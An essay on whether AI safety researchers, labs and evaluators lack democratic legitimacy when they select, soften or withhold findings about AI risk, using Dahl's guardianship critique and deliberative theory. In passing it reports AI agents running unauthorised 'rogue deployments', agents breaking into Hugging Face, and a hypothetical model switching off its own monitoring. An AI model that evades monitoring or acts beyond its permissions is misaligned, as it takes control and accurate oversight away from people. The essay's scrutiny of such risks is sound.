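# Democratic Legitimacy and Expert Control of Information about AI Risk

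## What it means to manage what the public hears about AI risk

Information stewardship is when a small group deliberately manages what others learn about AI risk by selecting, softening, overstating or withholding information. Those who practise it are mostly researchers, companies that build advanced AI, outside organisations that test it and donors who pay for some of the testing. They often know more about the dangers than any legislator, and they tend to have respectable reasons for choosing their words. Critics hold that such control over what everyone else believes can lack democratic legitimacy, even when the people in control mean well. Power has democratic legitimacy when it has a rightful claim to acceptance by those subject to it.

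### AI risk, AGI and the people who know about them

AI risk here means the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe for a society or for humanity. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as job losses. One malfunction is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. They judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in some of the relevant ones. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, examined a smaller and more immediate danger in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It concluded that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start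 small "rogue deployments", meaning sets of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but it did not think the agents could make these deployments highly robust. Evidence on the larger dangers still comes mostly from laboratory studies, modelling and theory, so assessments of them depend heavily on the judgement of the few people who can interpret it.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system about as capable as skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work, but definitions vary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores this from 0% to 100% using tests that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's mission statement defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025)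 cites a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a threshold of at least $100 billion in profits. The choice of definition matters to anyone announcing whether AGI has arrived. The systems that researchers scored in 2025 fail the well-educated-adult standard because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, they combine great knowledge with serious deficits in areas such as long-term memory. Someone using a different definition could honestly say that the same systems were AGI.

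Company staff know the most about what data went into a model, what went wrong during development and how the model did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies also keep more capable systems in-house than the ones they sell. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build, so an outside scientist who doubts a result cannot easily repeat the work. Staff also have the advantage of seeing a model while it is being developed. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that tests on a finished model could never have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

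Outside evaluators know roughly what the companies let them know. Since October 2026, six METR researchers have had Anthropic laptops, desks and internal tools comparable to those of the company's own risk staff. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic has given up any right to block METR's publications and can ask only for narrow removals, such as customer data. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its permission to publish. OpenAI's terms are tighter. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, an evaluator with a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm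 something.

The circle also includes government institutes and funders. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys companies on their safety practices, that it had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model. Funders have influence even without seeing a model, because they help decide which groups get to examine one. In a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" People in the circle also have social ties. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a field whose leading figures share donors and speak at the conferences of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the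 most good by quantitative reasoning. It says the field's work has long "excluded the public by design".

### From full disclosure to lying

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model switched off its own monitoring in 4 of 100 test runs. She can handle the finding in at least six ways.

| Practice | What she does with the finding |
|---|---|
| Full disclosure | She publishes the four runs, her method and her doubts about it. |
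| Selection | Her summary describes three tests that the model passed and leaves this one to an appendix. |
| Softening | She writes that the model "occasionally behaved in unexpected ways". |
| Overstatement | She tells a reporter that the model "escapes its monitors whenever it likes". |
| Withholding | She says nothing about the test. |
| Lying | She tells a committee that no model in her tests ever switched off its monitoring. |

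The order is rough. Overstatement pushes belief in the opposite direction from softening, and silence can mislead less than clever selection, because a listener who knows something is missing can allow for it. Some selection is also unavoidable, since a report that printed every transcript of every test would be too long to read and would inform hardly anyone. So a critic needs to ask how the speaker selects, and especially whether she is helping her audience to judge or steering it to a conclusion she has already picked.

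METR has been unusually frank about how it chose what to publish. For its early 2026 assessment, it wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and each company then approved which non-public facts METR could print. Until it gave that approval, a company could withdraw without any public announcement. METR noted a redaction only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says some interesting supporting detail was left out without a note. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, partly because its work depends on good relations with them. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final text. Most of this is selection, with some withholding. Readers can allow for it because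 METR disclosed it, but they must take METR's word that the missing material was minor.

### What legitimacy asks of people who issue no orders

"Legitimacy" has a sociological sense and a normative one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) takes the first from Max Weber, who held that a regime is legitimate when its participants believe in it, whether from tradition, faith in the rulers or trust in its legality. In the normative sense, legitimacy is a standard that power must meet regardless of what people believe. John Rawls asked what justifies the state's use of coercion. Joseph Raz asked what separates an authority that people merely obey from one that has the right to rule. He answered that people must comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following a legitimate authority's directives than by deciding for themselves.

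The complaint against information stewardship is normative, so the public's level of trust in AI scientists cannot settle it. The normative and descriptive senses of legitimacy still interact awkwardly here, because a group that manages what people hear also manages some of the beliefs on which its acceptance rests. David Beetham takes an intermediate view, that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of the people under it. This view has the same problem if the powerful supplied those beliefs.

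Good outcomes do not by themselves make it legitimate for experts to control what the public hears about AI risk. Philip Pettit counts a state as just if the social order it imposes promotes its citizens' freedom, and as legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way, so a state can be just without being legitimate. Similarly, an expert group's silence could lead to a wise law and still be an illegitimate way to influence it.

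The concept of legitimacy may not apply to evaluators at all. Most theories of legitimacy are about states and coercion, and the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* ties the idea to a ruling organisation that issues directives and normally enforces them. An evaluator issues none. Someone who thinks the concept does apply can reply that legislators issue directives, and that their claim to obedience rests partly on voters being able to judge what they do. An evaluator who settles the evidence for both legislators and voters has a share in the result and answers to nobody for it. As it stands, this reply would also cover newspapers, charities and competent lobbyists, who all influence what people believe. It should presumably be limited to exclusive sources, since a senator who distrusts the only account of an unreleased model has no way to run the tests,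 while a reader who distrusts one newspaper can buy another.

### Complaints that need different evidence

Critics of AI safety experts often mix other objections with the legitimacy objection, which would hold even if the experts were right about the risk. Some critics think the claims about risk are false, in which case the remedy is better science, and the experts owe the public a correction.

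Others suspect the experts' motives. Transformer cites a survey of 17 prominent safety experts in which Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, said that outsiders find it "difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations" when these so often lead to the same outcomes as deliberate power-seeking. That is a good reason for experts to explain their reasoning. But experts who hide a finding are still deciding for other people what they will know, even if they are sincere and unpaid.

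The complaint about information stewardship is easy to confuse with the complaint about technocracy, in which technical experts settle questions that citizens or their representatives would otherwise settle. Technocracy concerns power over decisions, such as the power to license a model or halt its training. Information stewardship is power over belief, the ability to shape what decision-makers take to be true. A group can have either power without the other. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) described a community "more than capable of shaping the public debate around AI" whose best-known demand, a moratorium on development, had done nothing to slow the companies down. Conversely, a regulator with the power to stop a model could give up control over information by publishing every test it had run. Power over belief still affects decisions indirectly.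 When a legislature can hear only one informed witness, that witness does much of the deciding even though the legislators still vote.

### A group of thirty people with a result

An invented case illustrates these distinctions. A nonprofit evaluation group of thirty people has access to a model that its developer has not released. The group finds that the model can carry out a months-long research project unaided. It chooses the experiments, runs them, corrects its own mistakes and writes up a result that specialists accept. The group's contract allows it to publish its conclusions if it leaves out trade secrets, so the group is free to decide whether to publish. Its members are sincere and have checked the finding as well as they can. They have no power to give anyone orders. Nobody outside the group and the developer knows about the finding, and the members must decide what to tell lawmakers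 and what to tell the public.

Even if the group says only what is true, it must choose how to describe the finding. Research is only one kind of cognitive work, so the finding falls short of AGI on any definition that requires breadth, but many listeners would say that a machine able to do a scientist's job is what they meant by the term. The group could publish the result and explain this dispute, write that "research capabilities continue to improve", brief a few legislators in private, or wait for the developer to release the model. The finding would interest people. A recent report on how much AI speeds up model development at Anthropic has already raised concern about AI that builds more powerful AI on its own, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

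Misuse is the most familiar reason for caution. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish all its safety information because some would be useful to malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The danger from malicious actors is an infohazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. A detailed account of how the group got months of research out of the model might help a thief or a hostile laboratory. This is a much stronger reason to withhold the method than to withhold the fact that the model can do the work.

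One reason to hide even the bare fact that a machine can do months of research is that rival companies and governments could learn from it that the prize is within reach, and race to get there. Safety researchers have a precedent in mind. Transformer reports that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the 2014 bestseller that brought fears of extinction to a wide public, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. One book and one company are weak evidence for a general rule of silence, and the argument is much weaker if rivals already have similar models.

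Another possible reason for saying nothing is that people might misunderstand. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer of a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else, and doubts that people in the field are very good at closing it. He also worries that a badly run popular movement would waste the experts' credibility and lose sight of existential risk among other causes. A committee that half understood the group's result might legislate against the wrong thing. The risk of misunderstanding seems a better argument for explaining carefully, perhaps over a few weeks, than for saying nothing.

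The case for candour starts with a choice lawmakers face, which Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early risks ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed. Major laws take years to write and pass, while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month. If the only people with the evidence withhold it for a year, they in effect make the choice to wait on everyone's behalf.

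Experts also make mistakes, and publication lets other people find them. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The thirty evaluators could also be wrong about their model, perhaps because somebody misread how much help it had received. If they keep the result to themselves, outsiders can't find the error or challenge any private advice the evaluators have based on it.

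If experts stay silent about AI risk, the public will still form opinions from what others say. Transformer argues that years of quiet work by safety researchers left a vacuum for lobbyists and populists to fill, and notes that Leading the Future, a pro-AI political fund, has reported raising more than $75 million. The companies do not deny that the public has an interest in what evaluators find. OpenAI said that public reporting from independent assessments "can give people a clearer view" of how laboratories manage the risks (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). A believer in esoteric morality, the view that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, might accept all this and still advise experts to keep quiet. The experts would then be deciding that people who would share in any catastrophe are better off not knowing how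 close it might be.

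## The charge that AI safety experts act as guardians

If the thirty evaluators keep their result from the public for the public's own good, they are relying on one of the oldest arguments against democracy. Plato thought philosophers should rule because they knew what was good for the city and other people did not. The American political scientist Robert Dahl called such rule guardianship. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he made the best case he could for it and then argued against it. The comparison is inexact because the evaluators hold no office, but critics of the AI safety field have made similar complaints for years.

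### Dahl's case for guardians, and his replies

Dahl gives the case to an imaginary debater named Aristos. In outline it runs:

1. Only people who are competent to govern should govern. Democrats already accept this, because they do not let children vote.
2. Competence requires knowledge of what is good for the community, enough virtue to pursue it, and technical knowledge of how to bring it about.
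3. Most adults lack at least one of these and have little time or wish to acquire it.
4. A minority has all of them, or could get them with the right training.
5. So the minority should govern.

The argument fits AI risk rather well. Few people can interpret tests of an advanced model, and fewer can run them. Many people with these skills chose their careers to prevent a catastrophe, and that motive looks like a kind of virtue.

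Dahl agrees that governments need experts but objects to giving them the final say. A patient who takes a doctor's advice can still refuse the operation or see another doctor, but the subjects of a guardian have no such choice. The example of children doesn't help Aristos much either, because Dahl presumes that each adult is the best judge of his or her own interests unless someone can show otherwise. He also points out that those in power have usually neglected the interests of people without a vote.

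He also denies that technical knowledge can settle policy. Nuclear strategists, one of his main examples, could estimate the damage from a strike but had no special knowledge of how many lives a country should risk for deterrence. Similarly, an AI evaluator may be the best person to estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but she has no more expertise than any other citizen on whether to accept that danger in return for faster medical research.

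Experts on AI risk disagree about which risks are most concerning. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's reasons and then answer again. They asked 272 experts to choose their three greatest concerns from a list of 24 risks, and 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice. Saeri and colleagues think better evidence could in principle resolve disputes about who is exposed to which risk, but they call disputes about who should be responsible largely normative, so more data would not end them.

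Dahl doubts the guardians' virtue too, since power gives even decent rulers the chance to confuse their own interests with everyone's. People also do not learn to make important decisions if they never make any.

Guardianship is a system of government, and AI safety experts do not govern. But near the end of the book Dahl describes a danger much closer to their situation. He feared a drift towards "quasi guardians", specialists whose knowledge gives them effective control of policy while elections continue, and he suspected that unequal knowledge might endanger democracy more than unequal wealth. His remedy was a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand citizens, chosen by lot, who would spend up to a year studying one issue with experts to advise them. One of his tests of a democratic process was "enlightened understanding", which requires that citizens have a fair chance to find out which choice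 would serve them best. This makes it hard to justify suppressing information that might have changed their minds.

### Knowing better does not make someone the boss

David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, concedes more to the experts than Dahl does. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he allows that political questions can have correct answers and that some people know those answers better than others. But he denies that this knowledge gives them a right to rule, and calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy. A dietitian may know what her neighbour ought to eat, but she has no right to make him eat it. Estlund holds that power over others needs a justification that every reasonable (in his term, "qualified") point of view could accept, and reasonable people will not agree on who is wise.

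Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, reach a related position by asking who should choose the values built into AI systems. They argue that because reasonable people disagree about values, nobody can prove that an expert's choice is correct, and democratic procedures are meant to supply a political justification instead. They also hold that certainty about what ought to be done would be enough to legitimise authority, which Estlund would reject. This difference is smaller than it looks for AI risk. An evaluator who proved that a model was dangerous would have settled a fact, but people would still disagree about how much danger to accept, and so about what ought to be done.

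Estlund's point means that the evaluators cannot justify deciding what a whole country would know by saying that they understand the matter better, even if they do. It does not by itself show that they acted as guardians, because they could say that they claim no authority over anybody and are merely keeping quiet.

### How a group can steer a vote without holding office

Suppose a committee of legislators is considering a licensing law for advanced models. It expects the law to cost $10 billion. The law will prevent $30 billion of damage if models that can do months of research alone come into wide use within two years, and none otherwise, so it is worth passing if the chance of this happening is more than one third. From the published evidence, the committee puts the chance at 0.2. The expected benefit is then $6 billion, and the committee votes no. If it had seen the evaluators' result,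 it would have put the chance at 0.6 and the expected benefit at $18 billion, and it would have voted yes.

The evaluators have in effect vetoed the law by staying silent, even though they did not lie and every legislator voted freely. If the evaluators had wanted the law but found nothing alarming, an exaggerated warning could have been just as effective in getting it passed.

Evaluators can change a committee's decision by withholding a finding only if three conditions hold. The committee must be close enough to its threshold for one finding to change the decision. No rival laboratory or leaker can be in a position to supply the same finding. And the committee must not know that the evaluators ran the test, or it would ask about the result and draw its own conclusions from a refusal. Under these conditions, the evaluators are also hard to punish. A minister who suppressed the same result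 would risk a parliamentary inquiry and defeat at the next election, but the evaluators risk very little because voters who never hear of the result cannot blame anyone for hiding it.

A group can also shape what legislators believe by choosing which dangers to test for, because if nobody tests for a danger, there are no findings about it to publish or withhold. *Whose Safety?* (2026) notes that leading companies' safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage severe risks, "emerge from internal design rather than democratic deliberation".

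Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety field's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions for an ethnography published in 2024. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found a close-knit community that had its own jargon, relied heavily on trust and reputation, and had a lot of influence on policy for its size. Trust helps a small group sort good claims from bad efficiently, but outsiders can't easily check it. *Epistemic Norms* proposes requiring researchers to share their materials publicly and disclose adversarial test results, so that outsiders can challenge the group's claims.

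### What the critics allege

The most detailed criticism came from inside the field. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021; revised as a book chapter in 2024) examines the study of existential risks, which are roughly the risks of human extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. AI is only one of the risks they discuss, but the study of existential risks shares much of its money and many of its people with AI safety.

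Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's best-known books and papers share a "techno-utopian approach". It combines the hope that technology will turn our descendants into something better than human, the view that morality is about maximising total well-being, and the view that we should often choose whatever is best for the very distant future. They suggest that few people hold all three beliefs, but their evidence is mostly indirect. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes the second belief. Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many members of the public would accept the hope about technology.

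Such values can affect what the public hears because they are built into the definitions. Under Nick Bostrom's original definition, a human race that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe. When the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from all causes in the next century at one in six, journalists repeatedly reported it as the chance of extinction. Ord did not conceal his definition, but readers who saw only the number would have been misled. Cremer and Kemp also doubt that anyone can assess the estimate's accuracy.

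Critics also object to the concentration of money. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation created by the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had made grants worth $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, not all of it on existential risk. It had also given $55 million to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, who both made fortunes in technology, had helped fund or found other institutes.

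Cremer and Kemp borrow the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group that a random draw would be unlikely to produce and that has decision-making powers. Existential risk researchers obviously meet the first condition. Whether they meet the second is more doubtful, since Cremer and Kemp document influence rather than decision-making powers. A report by the UN Secretary-General mentioned existential risks, Boris Johnson cited Ord while he was prime minister, and a think tank called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience passed researchers' advice to the British government. For this influence to become something like power, there must be a further condition like the one in the licensing example, where officials depend on the group for facts they cannot get elsewhere.

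Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* in reply to a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many of the statement's signatories ran AI companies. Lazar and colleagues warned against people who hope to make money by handing out fire and also to "be trusted as the firefighters". They thought the regulations these leaders proposed would entrench the leaders' own power. They wanted more attention for groups that had long warned about other harms from AI, and they asked whether there was a democratic majority anywhere for building AI that might pose this risk at all. They also assumed that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off. That assumption looks less safe since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the question about a majority does not depend on it.

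The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued in 2025 that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments". In its view, the belief that a machine that can solve everything is about to arrive is used to put data centres ahead of the climate, and it gives governments an excuse not to regulate existing AI. AI Now also thinks that talk of AGI favours technical experts over people who know a particular field, so that nurses and teachers are treated as casualties of a coming change rather than as people who could help direct it. It doubts that AGI is close, and cites a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce it. The survey dates from early 2025 and may be out of date, but the complaint about excluding nurses and teachers is reasonable even if AGI is close.

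AI Now also argues that warnings about existential risk backfire because they make flawed systems look all-powerful, which attracts users and strengthens the industry. This may be true, but it is a hard argument to make for anyone who objects to experts managing public belief, because a researcher who believed in the danger and kept quiet to avoid helping the industry would be managing public belief too. Lazar and colleagues have a stronger argument, since voters cannot say whether they want a technology built unless somebody tells them what it might do.

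### Who counts as an expert on AI risk

Claims that the field is unrepresentative often come without figures, but the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues provides some. It lists a region for 211 of its 272 panellists. Of those 211, 43.1% were from North America, 36.0% from Europe, 8.1% from Asia and 0.9% (two people) from Africa, which has nearly a fifth of the world's population. Men made up 68.4% of the panel and women 26.4%.

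These figures describe a broader group than the AI safety community. Saeri and colleagues counted as an expert anyone with substantial knowledge or experience of identifying, assessing or addressing harms from AI, and either two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of work. A hundred of the panellists claimed expertise in unfair discrimination and 34 in environmental harm. Only nine worked for a frontier AI company. The researchers tried to get a varied group, recruiting through a database of conference-goers and authors, colleagues' nominations, targeted outreach and a public form on which anyone could put themselves forward. Oceania supplied 15 panellists, almost as many as Asia, probably partly because several of the organisers work at the University of Queensland.

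In the study, even a broad panel whose organisers wanted diversity was mostly male and mostly from rich countries. We cannot infer from this whether the smaller group with access to unreleased models is more or less skewed.

Estlund argues that the skew might matter even if the experts are good at their jobs. Any group selected for its education may also share biases that come with class, sex or race, and these could do more harm than the education does good, even if nobody can yet name the biases. Steingrüber and Baum say that critics of expert rule should go beyond suspicion by estimating how large the bias is and showing that democratic methods do not have the same problem. Nobody seems to have done either for information about AI risk. The panel still gives a reason to be careful, because Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than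 their peers, and that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. A legislator who listened only to the specialists might get a more alarming picture of the risk than one who also consulted the forecasters.

### Do private speakers need a mandate?

A simple answer to most of these critics is that researchers are private citizens, who need no more of a mandate to write about AI risk than to write about beekeeping. Lazar and colleagues were not elected either. If people had to be representative to speak on public questions, hardly anyone could speak, and legislators are free to ignore what researchers tell them. The same answer seems to cover researchers who stay silent, since freedom of speech normally includes the freedom to say nothing.

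The reply that these experts are only exercising their rights to speak and to keep silent answers much of the charge. If a researcher has unusual values or a rich donor, that is a reason to argue with her, and perhaps to ask about the donor, but it does not make her speech illegitimate. However, a right to keep silent shows only that others may not force her to speak. She might still have wronged the people she kept in the dark, just as someone can wrong a friend without breaking any law. The reply also assumes that others can respond, which may be false if a group has exclusive access to the evidence, privileged access to officials, or enough money to decide which rivals survive.

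There is good evidence that evaluators have exclusive access to information. METR and Apollo have both seen material inside the companies that they could not freely publish. If an evaluator leaves something out, outsiders lack the facts to challenge the omission. Evaluators also get their access partly because their work reassures the public, so they can hardly treat their findings as private. They may have good reasons for withholding particular details, but they owe the public some explanation of those reasons.

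Privileged channels to lawmakers also exist, although they are less peculiar to AI safety than critics sometimes imply. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows working on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon denied that it was pushing a policy agenda. That December, Politico reported that technology companies including Google and Microsoft were helping to pay for an American Association for the Advancement of Science fellowship that placed AI specialists in Senate offices. American legislators have small staffs and have long borrowed expertise this way. Neither report showed that any fellow hid or distorted a finding.

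A channel of this kind weakens the free-speech answer when the advice stays private. A critic can reply to a published memo, but nobody can correct an adviser who tells a senator in confidence that a model is about to transform research, or that it isn't. Cremer and Kemp give an example of how much such advice can matter. Ord's book *The Precipice* recommended research on making AGI safe, rather than delaying or stopping it, and a Centre for Long-Term Resilience report aimed at British policymakers echoed the recommendation. Both were public, so anyone who preferred a moratorium could argue against them. If the same advice had been given only in private, policymakers could have ruled out a moratorium before its supporters knew that anyone was discussing it.

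The evidence about money is thinner and more personal. In a companion post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), Cremer described how colleagues had received the paper. She and her co-author published the 28th version, after more than twenty people had reviewed it. She wrote that some people who had told them the field was already diverse and welcomed criticism then tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending donors. Senior scholars also told the pair privately that criticising leading figures in effective altruism could cost them future grants. She added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

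Several funders replied underneath. One said that such criticism would not count against applicants in any decision he made, another said that whoever gave the warning did not speak for Open Philanthropy, and two offered to pay for more criticism. These replies are reassuring about the funders' stated intentions, but people who depend on a few donors may still censor themselves, without being asked, if they guess that the donors dislike something.

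One commenter went further and claimed that where wrong arguments would do harm if people believed them, funders had a responsibility to "reduce their reach", which amounts to guardianship. The commenter later explained that this meant only that donors should not pay to promote bad ideas, but others in the thread objected even to that, and one called such a responsibility "dictatorial". The defenders of donors had a fair point that a donor who worries about AI should not have to fund people who don't, just as a Christian charity may choose to fund Christians. One answer is that officials do not treat the charity's beneficiaries as neutral experts on whether God exists. A donor who funds most of the people a government consults on a technical question has more influence over the answer than a donor should want, even if the donor doesn't intend to use it.

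Nobody has shown that safety donors have deprived their opponents of funding. The technology industry has far more money than those donors, and Leading the Future's reported $75 million suggests that people who want less regulation can publicize their views. But opponents who can afford plenty of advertising still cannot check a test on a model they have no access to.

### Doctors, diversity and the unborn

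Another defence treats AI safety experts as part of an ordinary division of labour. Nobody can check everything for themselves, so we let pharmacologists judge drugs and engineers judge bridges without calling them guardians. The defence is right that we have to rely on experts, and Dahl would agree. But regulators can demand pharmacologists' data, and a patient can ask for a second opinion, whereas the evaluator of an unreleased model may be the only person who can give an opinion on it. In an ordinary division of labour, someone other than the expert also decides what the work is for. A doctor who hides a diagnosis because she fears the patient will choose the wrong treatment is making the patient's decision as well as doing her own job.

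Another defence is that the community is much more varied than its critics allege. Frazier, who was himself a director of the Center for Law and AI Risk, pointed out that it includes people from many countries and disciplines, among them law professors and computer scientists who build AI for a living. He thought this protected it from dismissal as "an insular and exclusive bunch". He counts people who share some of the community's doubts without calling themselves members, while critics who find uniformity tend to define the community narrowly as effective altruists, so the two sides are partly describing different groups. People who care unusually strongly about a danger are also naturally over-represented among those who study it. In any case, diversity would not answer the charge about information, because even evaluators who perfectly matched the world's population would need a reason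 for hiding their results from everyone else.

The most interesting defence is that democracies have a representation problem too, because the current electorate is a privileged minority that makes irreversible decisions for everybody else. People who would live in 2150 have no votes today, though a catastrophe might prevent them from living at all. If the living neglect them, somebody ought to speak for them, and a community devoted to the long-term future is an obvious candidate.

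Cremer and Kemp think democracies are safer than this suggests, because voters would die in a global catastrophe too and are unlikely to tolerate the risk of one if they understand it. They cite citizens' assemblies on climate change that recommended extensive action, and observe that people often accuse the public of being too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Their argument works only where the interests of living people and future generations coincide. An eighty-year-old might reasonably accept a gamble on AI that could cure her illness, while her great-grandchildren, if they could vote, would want her to wait.

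The defence shows that future people need advocates, perhaps official ones. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who advises public bodies and reports publicly. But a right to withhold evidence is much harder to justify. A child's appointed guardian usually answers to a court, but those who speak for the unborn can't be held to account in the same way, and people who favour opposite policies can both claim to represent them. One expert might hide a finding to prevent a race that could kill everyone, while another might hide the same finding to prevent a ban that would deny billions of future people a better life. If either expert was wrong, future people would have to live with the result, and their best protection is probably that somebody alive now can notice the mistake.

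## The deliberative argument: citizens cannot judge what they are not shown

People can catch an expert's mistake only if they can see the evidence. Deliberative democrats also treat seeing the evidence as a condition of legitimacy. They hold that political decisions are legitimate when free and equal citizens can justify them to one another through open reasoning. If they are right, the thirty evaluators who keep their result to themselves weaken the legitimacy of whatever law follows, even if nobody finds out.

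### The argument in five steps

1. A law binds people who disagree with it, so it is legitimate only if its supporters can justify it to them through public reasoning.
2. Public reasoning can justify a law only if citizens, or representatives acting for them, can examine the considerations that bear heavily on it.
3. Some considerations that bear heavily on AI law are facts about models that only a small group knows.
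4. When that group selects, softens, overstates or withholds these facts to steer the outcome, nobody else can examine them properly.
5. So a law that depends on the skewed information is less well justified to the people it binds, and to that extent less legitimate.

If a legislature passes a licensing law because an evaluator exaggerated a danger, companies should probably still obey it, but its supporters have not given them a good reason to bear the cost. The damage to the law's legitimacy is small if the legislature had plenty of other reasons to pass it, and large if the exaggeration swung the vote. Some of the damage remains even if the law works well. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* (Gutmann and Thompson, 2004) points out that when a government's main reason for a decision proves deceptive, this casts doubt on its respect for citizens as well as on the decision.

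Citizens have to rely on experts for most of the facts behind a law, and the deliberative argument may seem to rule this out. Gutmann and Thompson accept such reliance under two conditions. The experts must explain the basis of their conclusions in a way citizens can understand, and citizens must have some independent reason to trust them, such as a good record or review by other experts. An AI evaluator can meet the first condition by explaining her tests in plain language. The second is harder to meet because few other people have the access needed to check her work.

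### What Habermas, Cohen, and Gutmann and Thompson require

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas helped revive the idea of political deliberation. His discourse principle holds that a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could agree to it as a participant in an exchange of reasons (restated in Habermas 1998). He thought one person could not establish this by imagining everyone else's position, at least where people live differently and want different things.

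For the same reason, evaluators cannot justify silence by saying that informed citizens would have agreed with them. Researchers can try to find out what informed citizens would think by running a deliberative poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin. They question a representative sample, let its members study and discuss the issue, and then question them again. But Revel and Pénigaud (2025) stress in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that the result describes a hypothetical public, better informed than the real one. Evaluators who have not even run such a poll can only guess what people would accept.

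Habermas also held that ordinary conversation depends on norms of truthfulness, sincerity and justification. Chatterjee (2026), in *Jürgen Habermas saw deliberation as democracy's lifeblood*, explains that people in conversation assume they can challenge a claim and hear reasons for it. An evaluator who softens a finding to keep a committee calm relies on the committee assuming it can challenge her claims and hear her reasons.

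The American philosopher Joshua Cohen puts more weight on equality. His 1989 essay on deliberation and legitimacy, quoted in Peter's *Deliberative Democracy*, starts from an ideal association whose members settle its terms through "public argument and reasoning among equal citizens". Exclusive knowledge makes people unequal in an argument, even if they have equal legal rights. In a passage quoted in *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), Cohen acknowledges that his model and Habermas's both assume away inequalities of power. The ideal therefore implies that something is wrong when thirty people know what nobody else does, but offers them little guidance on what to do about it.

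Gutmann and Thompson's more practical theory centers on reciprocity, the idea that people who want to impose a law on others owe them reasons that the others can understand and could not reasonably reject if they too were looking for fair terms of cooperation. Habermas and the early Cohen treated reasoned consensus as the ideal, though neither expected to see much of it. Gutmann and Thompson think some disagreements will and should survive any amount of discussion, so they want decisions to be provisional, binding for now but open to challenge later. Their theory also includes substantive principles, such as basic liberties, which they consider open to revision too.

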